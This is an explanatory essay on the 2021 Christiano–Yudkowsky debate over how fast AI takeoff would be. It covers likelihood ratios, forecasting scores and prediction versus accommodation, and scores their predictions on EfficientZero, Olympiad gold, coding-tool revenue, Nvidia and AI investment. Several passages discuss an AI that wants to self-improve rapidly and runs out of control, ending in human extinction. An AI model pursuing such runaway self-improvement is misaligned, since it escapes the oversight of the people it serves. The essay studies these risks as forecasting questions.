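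The calculation assumes that somebody starts a slow FOOM as soon as it is worth starting. Christiano said nobody was trying to build a self-improving AI in 2021 because it would be a big engineering project and the result would be uselessly slow. If everyone in the example waited until year 10, the first FOOM would take less than six days, even though the graph was perfectly smooth. A smooth graph therefore leads to a slow takeoff only if somebody starts a FOOM while it is still slow.

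Yudkowsky didn't accept that such a graph existed. If the time needed halved every year, it would be about a billion times shorter after thirty years, so he asked whether GPT-3 would FOOM if it had a billion times as long as the systems of thirty years later. He thought it wouldn't. He also doubted that anybody could get there by spending a quadrillion dollars on a bigger GPT-3. Cotra, who had suggested a price in the quadrillions, explained that she had meant some other design. Christiano also agreed about GPT-3, since it would just keep producing web pages. But he thought that wanting to FOOM was separate from being clever enough to do it quickly, and that an AI would need only modest abilities before it made sense to say it wanted to.

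All three therefore accepted that for some AI systems the time needed is infinite. Cotra suggested that they disagreed about what happens when it first becomes finite. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a fairly large number and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

Her diagnosis explains how they could agree on the order of events and the eventual result yet expect such different takeoffs. But it is hard to test, because an AI that would need sixteen years to FOOM might look much like one that never could, especially if nobody has asked it to try. Researchers still disagree about whether there is a big step ahead. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which some participants saw a fairly clear and continuous route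 to automating AI research, while others saw large obstacles, and one spoke of a "quantum leap".

### The last six months

Near the end of their first conversation, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether Yudkowsky's scenario had any observable sign before the world ended. Christiano said that discovering a simple core of general intelligence wouldn't do, because the end would apparently follow at once. Yudkowsky said it might not be quite immediate, and that in some sad scenarios there would be a tiny benefit in Christiano declaring him right six months before the end.

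Christiano replied, "I care a lot about the 6 months before the end personally." He thought the situation would probably be clear by then without any bet. Yudkowsky said he cared about those months too, because he might have worked out what to do with them by then, though he wasn't sure yet. He was more pessimistic about whether other people would notice what was happening.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the view that without a fast takeoff, society would have time to observe the early signs, debate them and respond. If people can use that time well, the endpoint may depend on the path. This differs from an ice cube melting in a hot drink, where nobody intervenes to change the outcome.

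Yudkowsky didn't believe that extra time would change the outcome. He allowed that a company might first make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months, but he wrote that everyone would still die. If the operators of a dangerous AI saw the warning signs and stopped, he expected them to fail at making it safe and somebody else to go ahead anyway. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called it obvious that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem "or even try very hard". Anyone who is certain of the outcome for this reason is relying on predictions about how researchers, companies and governments will behave along the way.

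## What a near-term result can show about a long-term theory

Christiano wanted to compare forecasts for the next few years before either man claimed that events had proved him right. How much such a comparison could show about takeoff depends on how differently they forecast those years and whether their forecasts come from the beliefs they disagree about.

Suppose Ann gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and Ben gives 30%. If it rains, Ann gave twice as much probability as Ben to what happened. This number, 0.6/0.3 = 2, is the likelihood ratio, and a listener can use it to update her trust in them:

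new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ann gives a 60% chance of rain and Ben gives 30%. If it rains, someone who began by thinking Ben four times as likely as Ann to have the better weather model should now think him only twice as likely. If it stays dry, the odds move towards Ben by a factor of 1.75, because he gave dry weather a 70% chance and Ann gave it 40%.

Forecasters often use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. Suppose Ann gave rain a 60% chance, Ben gave it 30%, and it rained. In base 2, Ann scores log₂ 0.6 = −0.74 and Ben scores log₂ 0.3 = −1.74. The gap is one bit, which always means a likelihood ratio of 2. Adding such gaps across separate forecasts is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios. The score also rewards honesty. If Ann believes the chance of rain is 60%, her expected score is −0.97 if she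 says so and −1.42 if she says 90%.

If Ann and Ben both forecast a 60% chance of rain, the likelihood ratio between their forecasts is 1 whether or not it rains. Similarly, if Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about everything people can observe before takeoff, those observations should not change a reader's odds between their theories.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did look for a difference between their predictions. In an exchange recorded by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano asked whether graphs of a model's errors against its size would look distinctive once AI hit the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked whether those graphs had jumped when researchers introduced transformers, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano said not really, though he had only one graph in mind. Yudkowsky then said it wouldn't much contradict his view if the decisive technology brought no big jump on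 existing tasks, and instead improved much faster on tasks that few people were working on, so a smooth graph could hardly count as evidence against his view.

### Eight surprising events

Christiano proposed pooling many small disagreements. Suppose he gives each of eight possible surprising events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. Each event that doesn't happen favours Christiano by a factor of 0.96/0.88, or about 1.09. If none of the eight happens, the combined factor is (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. Each event that does happen favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.12/0.04 = 3. If exactly one happens, the other seven reduce the factor in Yudkowsky's favour to 3 × (0.88/0.96)⁷, or about 1.6.

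| Events that happen | Chance if 4% is right | Chance if 12% is right | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 36% | 2.0 towards Christiano |
| 1 | 24% | 39% | 1.6 towards Yudkowsky |
| 2 | 3.5% | 19% | 5.3 towards Yudkowsky |
| 3 or more | 0.3% | 6% | 20 towards Yudkowsky |

Eight bets would give only weak evidence for the effort of agreeing on them. Even if Yudkowsky is right that each event has a 12% chance, there is more than a one in three chance that none of the eight happens and Christiano comes out ahead. To shift the odds between their views by a factor of 20 on average, they would need about 76 such bets if Christiano's probability is right and 54 if Yudkowsky's is.

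The calculation also assumes that the events are independent, so that for someone who accepts either man's number, learning the outcome of one event doesn't change the probability of the others. Events in AI are often connected, because a better training method may improve mathematics, programming and translation together. In the extreme case, either all eight events happen or none does, so together they provide only as much evidence as one event. If none happens, Christiano gains a factor of only 1.09 instead of 2.

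Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano could publish his view of the next five years and get credit for it, whether or not anybody disagreed. Christiano didn't see what people would learn from that. If he listed twenty surprising events and two of them happened, nobody could tell whether the result supported him or Yudkowsky without knowing the probabilities Yudkowsky had given the same events. Suppose Christiano had given each event 5% and Yudkowsky had given each 20%. Two events happening would then favour Christiano by a factor of 1.4, while three would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 3.4.

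The second set needn't come from Yudkowsky, though. He said readers should be impressed by anyone who correctly predicts how one company's shares will do relative to others, even if he had predicted nothing. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so they can serve as the rival forecast.

### What it costs to leave things open

Some forecasters spread their probability widely because they think the future is hard to predict. Suppose one of these doubters gives a 40% chance that some measure will grow smoothly next year and 60% that the trend will break, while a gradualist gives 80% and 20%. Smooth growth would double the odds in the gradualist's favour, and a break would triple them in the doubter's.

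One break therefore helps the doubter more than one smooth year hurts him, but smooth years may be much more common. After four smooth years and one break, the gradualist is ahead by a factor of 2⁴/3, or about 5. After three smooth years and two breaks, they are almost level. The doubter gets ahead in the long run only if the trend breaks in more than about 39% of years.

Smooth growth would count against the doubter even if neither outcome would surprise him. If a break would support his view, the absence of one has to support the gradualist's. A reader who starts out undecided between the two should give smooth growth a 60% probability. Smooth growth would raise her confidence in the gradualist from 50% to 67%, and a break would lower it to 25%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, those two figures average 50%, which is the confidence she started with.

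Yudkowsky took roughly the doubter's position on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of 2021. Christiano expected its value to rise quickly to some starting level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano got his own forecast and Yudkowsky got "literally anything else".

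Neither man gave probabilities, but in an invented example, Christiano gives 55% to steady growth, 30% to stagnation and 15% to a leap, while Yudkowsky gives 30%, 30% and 40%. Steady growth then favours Christiano by a factor of 1.8, a leap favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 2.7, and stagnation favours neither. This fits Christiano's objection to the proposed bet. He said he was probably no more surprised than Yudkowsky when a product failed to make money, but big jumps in value did surprise him, so he wanted to bet on whether growth would be above or below some figure.

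They would still have needed to say what counts as a jump. When they discussed machine translation, Christiano suggested measuring revenue growth on a logarithmic scale and asking whether most of it came in years when revenue less than tripled. Suppose revenue doubles in each of four years and grows tenfold in a fifth. That is about 7.3 doublings, of which 3.3 came in the tenfold year, so growth counts as mostly smooth. If revenue instead doubles in each of three years and grows sixteenfold in a fourth, four of the seven doublings came in one year, so growth counts as jumpy. Someone who expects jumps can give a probability for each outcome without knowing when the jumps will come.

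Lulls in AI progress are harder to interpret as evidence than jumps. A commenter on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky and Christiano both seemed to dismiss the possibility that progress would hit an obstacle and level off for a while. Rob Bensinger replied that, as he understood them, Yudkowsky would be much less surprised by lulls than Christiano, because important insights were still missing and insights arrive irregularly. Bensinger didn't know how long a lull would have to last to surprise Yudkowsky. Christiano agreed that he generally expected smoother progress, but thought that Yudkowsky's expectation of advanced AI arriving sooner probably mattered more here. He added that lulls happen more easily than spurts, since a slowdown in investment growth is enough to cause a lull.

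A lull in AI progress can support one of Yudkowsky's beliefs and count against another. Suppose a five-year lull is twice as likely if insights arrive irregularly, but half as likely if advanced AI is close. For someone who holds both beliefs, the two effects cancel out. Without numbers, that person could easily remember the first effect and forget the second.

### Predicting and explaining afterwards

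Christiano admitted that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a paper with a surprisingly large improvement or a laboratory failing to invest in bigger models. He saw significantly more evidence for the other side. But he wanted forecasts in advance because they could correct for his hindsight and for his inability to work out what Yudkowsky's view implied.

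Yudkowsky wanted the same from Christiano. He wrote that it wasn't enough for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him, because people can always draw a straight line once they know which graph to draw. Memory can easily distort a likelihood ratio. If someone would have given an event a 30% chance beforehand but later remembers giving it 80%, he inflates the ratio in his theory's favor by a factor of 2.7.

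Philosophers of science have long argued about whether a theory gets more support from predicting a fact than from being made to fit a fact already known, which they call accommodation. Patrick Maher imagined a person who predicts a hundred coin tosses and gets the first 99 right. Anyone watching would expect the last prediction to be right too, because that person evidently has some way of knowing the results. If someone else copies out the first 99 results after seeing them and then guesses the last toss, nobody should trust that guess, even if the two lists are identical. Roger White argues that prediction has this advantage because it is evidence about how people arrived at a theory. Successful predictions are what one would expect if they used a method that tends to lead to the truth.

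John Worrall holds that how well a fact supports a theory depends on whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, not on which came first. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915, Einstein's theory of gravity gave the right figure without being adjusted to fit it, so the old observation was strong evidence for Einstein's theory.

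By Worrall's standard, the jump from chimpanzees to humans is poor evidence for Yudkowsky's core of generality, because Yudkowsky used that jump to work out what the core must be like. Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo, that a large laboratory had entered a neglected field, is harder to judge. It would deserve some credit if he already believed that such fields are prone to jumps and didn't adopt the idea to explain Go. Outsiders can't check what he believed in 2015 as easily as they can check a dated forecast.

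### Do the same beliefs produce both forecasts?

Even a long run of good predictions supports a view of takeoff only if the same beliefs produce both the near-term forecasts and the long-term one. Christiano expected to beat Yudkowsky partly for what he called "boring reasons", since he thought he knew more about current AI. If he won for that reason, the result would show that he was well informed about current AI without supporting his view that takeoff will be slow.

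To reduce this problem, he proposed that both men publish their forecasts and reasons, let knowledgeable readers point out facts they had missed, and then revise. Any remaining differences would be more likely to come from their general views than from what each happened to have read.

Christiano claimed that his near-term forecasts, such as those of next year's test scores, came from the same beliefs as his view of takeoff. He thought that breaks in measured trends are rare, that AI would keep attracting more investment with fairly predictable results, and that general AI would not be an exception to these patterns. He suspected that Yudkowsky might accept his forecasts of test scores but ask what they had to do with general AI. If Yudkowsky's view was unrelated to every near-term question they disagreed about, Christiano wrote, that was an important asymmetry between them.

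How much these bets should change a forecast of takeoff depends heavily on how strongly the reader connects rare trend breaks with slow takeoff. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that trend breaks in AI are rare, and thinks a slow takeoff is 80% likely if they are and 40% likely if they aren't, which makes it 60% likely overall. Christiano then wins sixteen of the bets described above, with none of the events happening. This multiplies the odds that breaks are rare by 4, so her 50% rises to 80%, and her probability of slow takeoff rises from 60% to 72%. If she sees a weaker connection and puts the two figures at 65% and 55%, the same bets raise it only to 63%, and if she sees no connection, it stays at 60%.

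Yudkowsky had a reason to think that near-term results were only weakly connected to his long-term theory. In the conversation of 21 September, he said he was so worried about general AI largely because he expected it to be different from earlier technologies such as coal or nuclear weapons. Christiano accepted that as a description of Yudkowsky's view, but said it didn't seem to include any short-term predictions that AI would be different. He had earlier remarked that both of them expected AI to look much like other things in the near future, and that each then followed that process to what he saw as its natural endpoint. If so, the bets would mostly test expectations they shared.

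Skill at extrapolating a trend may not help when the trend breaks. The owner of the bookshelf with short screws could have predicted each day that it would stay up, and he would have been right until the day it fell. But the visitor who knew about plaster, and expected the shelf to fall eventually, would have made the same daily forecasts, so the owner's record was no evidence that the shelf would hold.

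Christiano and colleagues record a similar doubt from Bensinger. He asked readers to suppose that some algorithm, unlike current methods, can do science about as well as people without enormous computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he was confused about how the rule that innovations almost always have little impact could be evidence about it. The rule does seem nearly useless for that purpose, since bridges and solar panels would presumably have developed in the same way whether or not the algorithm existed. But it may help predict how people would find the algorithm, and in particular whether they would build worse versions first. The recent history of AI is better evidence for that than the history of bridges, because the same laboratories would be doing the searching.

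Bensinger also accepted that some near-term results would matter. In a later comment, he called the predictability of AI progress a real point of disagreement. He said that he and Yudkowsky would change their minds a good deal if somebody forecast it amazingly well for years, in advance rather than in hindsight. He didn't expect to learn much from his own attempts or Yudkowsky's, because he was fairly sure that neither of them knew how to make such forecasts.

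Another commenter described a view that directly connects near-term jumps to takeoff. The commenter expected many cases in which making a model a hundred times larger would improve its ability disproportionately, with a median guess of at least a hundred such jumps by 2030. A FOOM would be an especially large jump, perhaps larger than 99 in 100 of the earlier ones, that set off further jumps. If each jump independently had a 1% chance of being large enough, a hundred jumps would give a 63% chance of at least one that large. People could then learn about takeoff by counting jumps and measuring their sizes. They would still have to guess how much bigger the rare ones are, because a record of mostly small jumps can't show this very precisely. The commenter wasn't sure whose view this was, but guessed that it was closer to Christiano's.

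### Protecting the core of a theory

A theory of takeoff may also survive a failed forecast, because its defenders can blame something other than the theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists do this routinely, and often with good reason. He described a research programme as a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of further assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They worked out where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. For Lakatos, a programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if they only explain away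 failures.

The auxiliary assumptions that could protect Christiano's theory from a failed prediction are largely claims about investment. Yudkowsky worried that even if AI suddenly mastered Olympiad mathematics, Christiano could reply that there hadn't been much money in the field. But Christiano said this was unlikely to happen soon, so an early success would count against him.

In Yudkowsky's case, the core is the claim that general intelligence arrives suddenly and soon runs out of control, and the belt of supporting assumptions relies heavily on regulation. Christiano said his main update from their first discussion was that Yudkowsky didn't really expect anyone to come out of nowhere with an AI that earned a lot of money, even if they could do so with one that ended the world. Regulation and general sluggishness would limit the earnings. This removed most of the easy tests, because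 earnings had been Christiano's only general measure of whether a technology was a big deal.

But if regulation is what keeps AI's income smooth, jumps should be more common where there are few rules. Yudkowsky said this himself: if he were to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated product such as Codex or romantic chatbots. Lakatos approved of this kind of adjustment because people can check it. A few minutes later, Yudkowsky added that competition between sellers might keep their earnings from Codex far below its value to users, and that the gap might not change much as the technology improved. That may well be true, but it would mean that smooth earnings from an unregulated product no longer counted for much against his view either.

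## The predictions put on record in 2021 and how they have fared

Christiano and Yudkowsky put about ten predictions on record between September and November 2021, some in the chats and some in LessWrong comments. Only one has a probability from both men. Many of the others were guesses that Christiano made within a minute or two of Yudkowsky asking, so they are weak evidence of how well either man could have forecast with more time.

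### The search for bets

Christiano offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. In a second log, he said he expected to do better on "practically any category of predictions we can specify" (Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021). He thought he would lose to specialists in a field but would beat a good general forecaster who didn't know machine learning.

Yudkowsky had trouble choosing an event. He thought the future was mostly hard to predict, with a few exceptions, and he found it just as hard to name one that Christiano felt strongly about. Whenever he tried, he said, he heard that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano's theory described. Some of his suggestions were extreme, such as a developer spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, which Christiano didn't expect until after the world had faced the main danger from AI.

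Yudkowsky also said it was very difficult to find anything that might happen within five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. He suggested collecting a few smaller disagreements first. At one point he proposed arguing about the past instead, since they could look up what had happened. Christiano was willing, but worried that the winner would just be whoever knew more about the chosen subject.

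### EfficientZero

The first test came from a research paper that Yudkowsky brought up on 3 November 2021. It described EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He considered this kind of program central to reaching general AI and believed DeepMind had worked hard on it.

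The frame counts suggest a 2,000-fold improvement, but MuZero had also learned to play better than EfficientZero. Yudkowsky said from the start that he didn't know how many frames MuZero would have needed to match EfficientZero. Rohin Shah noted that EfficientZero scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best program on a standard test. Yudkowsky objected that a ratio of scores means little, and asked how much more data the older program would need to catch up. Gwern estimated about four times as much.

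Christiano compared EfficientZero's fourfold gain with earlier progress. He guessed that MuZero had been twice as efficient as the best program of the year before, which had been four times as efficient as its predecessor. By that estimate, efficiency had risen eightfold in two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. A fourfold gain would take about 1.3 years at that rate, so EfficientZero, which made it in one year, was about four months ahead of the trend. A 2,000-fold gain would have put it more than six years ahead.

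Christiano also thought that few people had been trying to do well on this test. A small academic group held the previous record, and DeepMind hadn't designed MuZero to learn from so little data. EfficientZero combined MuZero's planning method with a better way of predicting what would happen next in the game, similar to the one the academic group had used. Christiano said the result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had recently made a similar effort and failed. In that case, he might have given a new project only a 10–20% chance of making big progress.

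Yudkowsky complained that Christiano could excuse any large jump by saying it came from a neglected area, and that general AI might come from one too. Christiano agreed that his view depended on general AI not coming from a neglected area. He expected people to have put far more work into anything close to world-changing AI than they had put into the language models of 2021.

Later information supported Christiano. DeepMind published similar results almost immediately, so outsiders weren't far ahead of it. Someone at DeepMind also told Beth Barnes, another participant, that DeepMind had tried the main technique earlier but then ignored it for a while because the company wasn't focused on learning from little data.

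Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why Yudkowsky hadn't withdrawn his claim as soon as Gwern's estimate appeared. Yudkowsky agreed that he should have paused there, because a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software. He later told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that this was a small amount of evidence for Christiano's view.

He added that a world with occasional jumps still looks smooth most of the time, so Christiano would gain a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more every year or two. Christiano accepted that one result should change people's views only slightly. Still, the episode is a fair test of trend extrapolation, because Christiano reached the right answer by asking how fast progress had been before and how much effort had gone into it, while Yudkowsky was still treating the result as a huge jump.

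### The Olympiad prediction

The only prediction with two probabilities was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. A gold medal usually takes about five complete solutions, though four are enough in some years.

In a LessWrong thread in November 2021, Yudkowsky asked what Christiano thought AI would be unable to do in mathematics over the next five years. Christiano replied that an Olympiad gold was "significantly more than 5 years away". Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and an Olympiad gold in 2024.

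Christiano first put the chance of a gold by 2024 at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance by the end of 2025 at under 4%. He then looked at past problems and found that he had underestimated how often solving four of them was enough for a gold. His final figures were 8% for a gold by 2025 and 4% for solving the hardest problem in any contest up to then.

When a reader told Yudkowsky that forecasters on Metaculus gave the event about an 8% chance by 2025, he answered that his probability was at least 16%. He thought theorem-proving had a lot of untapped potential because the methods of the time seemed "a bit weird" to him and few people were working on it. He suspected that it needed a new technique, as Go had before AlphaGo, as well as more money.

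This forecast was a poor test of trend extrapolation. Christiano said at the time that the answer was hard to get from a trend line, because people had only recently begun serious work on the problem and the forecast reached several years ahead. It wasn't much of a test of Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence either, since nothing in that theory implies 16% rather than 8%.

In February 2022 Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky should gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and that he himself should gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did. One reader thought a full bit was far too much because neither man had studied the question closely. Christiano largely agreed, and said it would be reasonable not to update much.

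#### What happened in July 2025

In 2024 a specialised Google DeepMind system solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, and had far more time than the students. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of that year's six problems, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold.

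Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote detailed terms for conceding. They appear on the page of a play-money market on the site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to be built before the contest, keep to the students' time limits, and produce enough complete solutions for a gold, with no partial credit. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or make many attempts and report the best. Christiano said he would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

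The announced results appear to meet these terms. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and that three former Olympiad medallists marked each solution and agreed on the scores. Google gave its model a collection of worked solutions and some general hints, which the terms did not forbid, and the Olympiad's own markers confirmed its score. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons with human contestants, because small changes to the conditions can turn a bronze-level performance into a gold-level one. His warning matters less for this prediction, which was about whether an AI would reach the score under the stated conditions.

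The Manifold market was at 45% before the contest and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. It could resolve "yes" once either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

Yudkowsky also described the course of events fairly well. He had imagined a shocking headline and then a gold the following year, and both came one year later than in his example. The 2024 system partly fits his guess about a new technique, because it combined a language model with a learning method from DeepMind's game-playing programs. The 2025 models fit it less well. OpenAI said its model wasn't specialised for the Olympiad and relied on general reinforcement learning methods and much longer thinking time.

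Christiano's second prediction held. In 2025, neither company's model solved the sixth problem, the hardest under his definition. The definition mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved the problem that the company called the hardest in the contest, but not the one picked by the rule Christiano had set in advance. His view that AI would take longer to solve hard combinatorics problems also fits the results from both years.

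#### How surprising was the gold?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals showed little about progress in AI's abilities. It uses the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five problems the models solved between 5 and 25 and the one they missed at 50. An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but this one had a single, exceptionally hard problem.

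AI had already solved harder problems than those five. By May 2025, Google's Deep Think had solved an American contest problem rated 30 for difficulty, and Google's 2024 Olympiad system had solved one rated 40. Epoch AI therefore saw the gold mainly as a gain in reliability, because the models had one attempt at each problem and gave five proofs without a logical gap.

Epoch AI's comparison is a good reason not to treat July 2025 as a sudden leap, but it does little to justify Christiano's 8%. It set the Olympiad results against what AI could do a few months earlier, whereas Christiano was forecasting from 2021. A large part of what he had thought unlikely had already happened by early 2025, when such problems were within reach. An easier set of problems helped the models, but his estimate had included lucky years.

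Before the result, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well from competing in the Olympiad. He added that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they differed most. A person who can choose one question out of many will tend to find the other person's worst estimate.

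Other forecasters did no better. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Christiano's probability was about 3.5 times the superforecasters' figure, and Yudkowsky's was about 7 times. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad project, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a much easier mathematics test by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

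In the February 2022 post, Christiano wrote that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on people's effort than on gradual increases in model size. He expected a smaller change in the same direction if an AI won gold in only some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. The AI's actual performance fit this second case. So he regarded the result as evidence about takeoff, even though there was no trend to extrapolate.

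### Coding tools, translation and cars

In his September chat with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants, and so on". He said they would make programming much faster well before the end of the world. His guess for Codex was under $10 million a year at first, doubling each year. Yudkowsky allowed for either stagnation or a sudden leap and gave no figure.

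Christiano's guess puts revenue from coding tools at no more than $10 million in 2022. If revenue started at $10 million and doubled every year, it would reach $40 million in 2024, $80 million in 2025 and $160 million in 2026.

Actual revenue was far higher. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in July 2024 that GitHub Copilot, which originally ran on Codex, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Press reports had put GitHub's revenue at the time of the purchase at $200 million to $300 million a year. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, six months after its general release. In February 2026 the company reported more than $2.5 billion.

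Claude Code alone was therefore earning about fifteen times what Christiano had guessed the whole market would earn in 2026. Growth from $10 million in 2022 to $2.5 billion in early 2026 is eight doublings in about four years, or one every six months. The prediction is harder to score if it covers only the original Codex model, because OpenAI withdrew that model in 2023 and later reused the name for another product.

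The result doesn't clearly favour Yudkowsky's picture either. Coding tools began as weak assistants and improved over several years, as Christiano expected, and neither of Yudkowsky's two examples came about. But income from the tools probably more than tripled in 2025, since Claude Code and its rival Cursor each passed $1 billion in annualised revenue that year. When discussing translation, Christiano had treated a tripling as the sign of a jumpy year. He had no revenue history to extend in 2021, so his figures mostly tested his general expectation that new products start small and grow steadily. The coding tools did start small, but they grew much faster than he guessed.

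On 4 November Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median guess was that real-time text translation would be about as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought speech translation would probably work too, with more delay and at a higher cost, but that ordinary video calls wouldn't include it.

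That was a good forecast of the technology. By 2024 language models could translate a conversation well, and OpenAI demonstrated spoken translation in May of that year, while most people's video calls still had no built-in spoken translation. He was less accurate about the business. He guessed that translation would bring in only tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly because Google would give it away. In May 2024 investors valued DeepL, a single translation company, at $2 billion, which suggests the market was larger than he guessed.

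Christiano also gave Tesla a one in three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If it didn't, he thought there was a 10% chance that Waymo, Google's sister company, would be operating in about half of America's big cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's system still needed a driver to supervise it, and Waymo was carrying passengers in only a few cities. He had considered both outcomes more likely than not, so they count slightly in his favour, but Yudkowsky gave no probabilities to compare with his.

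Yudkowsky made a bolder guess in 2021, "very tentatively", that general AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars became commercial. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities, so on a plain reading he was wrong. But one reader took him to mean cars that can drive anywhere a person can, and those don't exist yet. The guess shows how soon he thought AI might kill everyone, but he gave no number, so it shouldn't count for much.

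### Nvidia's lead

Christiano's clearest miss was about Nvidia, which makes the graphics chips (GPUs) that developers use to train most AI. In September 2021 he said Nvidia was selling them for about ten times what they cost to make. He thought the company had kept its lead because the market for AI chips had been too small to attract much competition. He expected that as the market grew, rivals such as Google would catch up and the markup would shrink.

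Christiano predicted "a relative fall in nvidia compared to other AI-exposed companies", though he said its shares might do well in a general AI boom. When Yudkowsky asked which other companies he meant, Christiano suggested TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips. He had lost a similar bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%, and he said this made him like the new bet even more.

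Christiano was slightly ahead at first. Semiconductor shares fell in 2022, and Nvidia's fell further than TSMC's. But by the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares were worth about eight times their value at the time of the chat, and TSMC's about two and a half times.

Nvidia's markup also grew, contrary to Christiano's forecast. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022. It dropped to 57% the next year and reached 75% two years after that. A 65% margin means selling products for about 2.9 times their direct cost, and a 75% margin means selling them for 4 times. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they are lower than Christiano's estimate for AI chips alone.

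Demand grew enormously at the same time. According to Fortune in August 2026, Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to late July was $96.2 billion, more than three times its revenue for the whole year to January 2022. Christiano gave no date for the end of Nvidia's lead, and large AI developers now use other chips too. Anthropic, for example, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million Google chips. Nvidia could still decline eventually, but anyone who had acted on his forecast would have done badly over the following five years.

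This prediction tested an assumption behind Christiano's case for gradual takeoff. He expected competitors to close a valuable lead once enough money was at stake, and for several years they didn't. Yudkowsky noticed the problem during the chat, calling Nvidia's position "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Christiano did worse than the market on this prediction, but Yudkowsky can't claim much credit, because he said he had no counter-prediction when Christiano invited him to make one.

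### Trillions of dollars

Christiano expected people to spend trillions of dollars on AI before takeoff, on research, hardware and new computing clusters, funded partly by soaring company valuations. He thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions as well, and that Google and its peers might each grow from around 1% of the American economy to 10–20%. He also expected developers to bid up the price of the materials and equipment they needed.

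Yudkowsky said that this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and asked for something earlier that they could bet on. He thought investment would rise that far only if AI, like Bitcoin, could make huge profits in a way that regulators couldn't block. He didn't see where most of the revenue could come from, given regulation. Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, robots, solar panels and computers, and that at least one country would probably let people build things.

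Spending has moved a long way towards Christiano's figure. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, citing Financial Times figures, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Another 77% rise would bring the total to about $1.3 trillion in 2027. Some of this money goes on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but the total also leaves out many other companies. Memory chip prices began to rise sharply in late 2025 as data centres bought up the supply, which fits his forecast about inputs.

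Revenue is much further behind. In August 2026 Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Together they make about a tenth of a trillion dollars. The investment depends heavily on hopes of future profit, as Christiano predicted.

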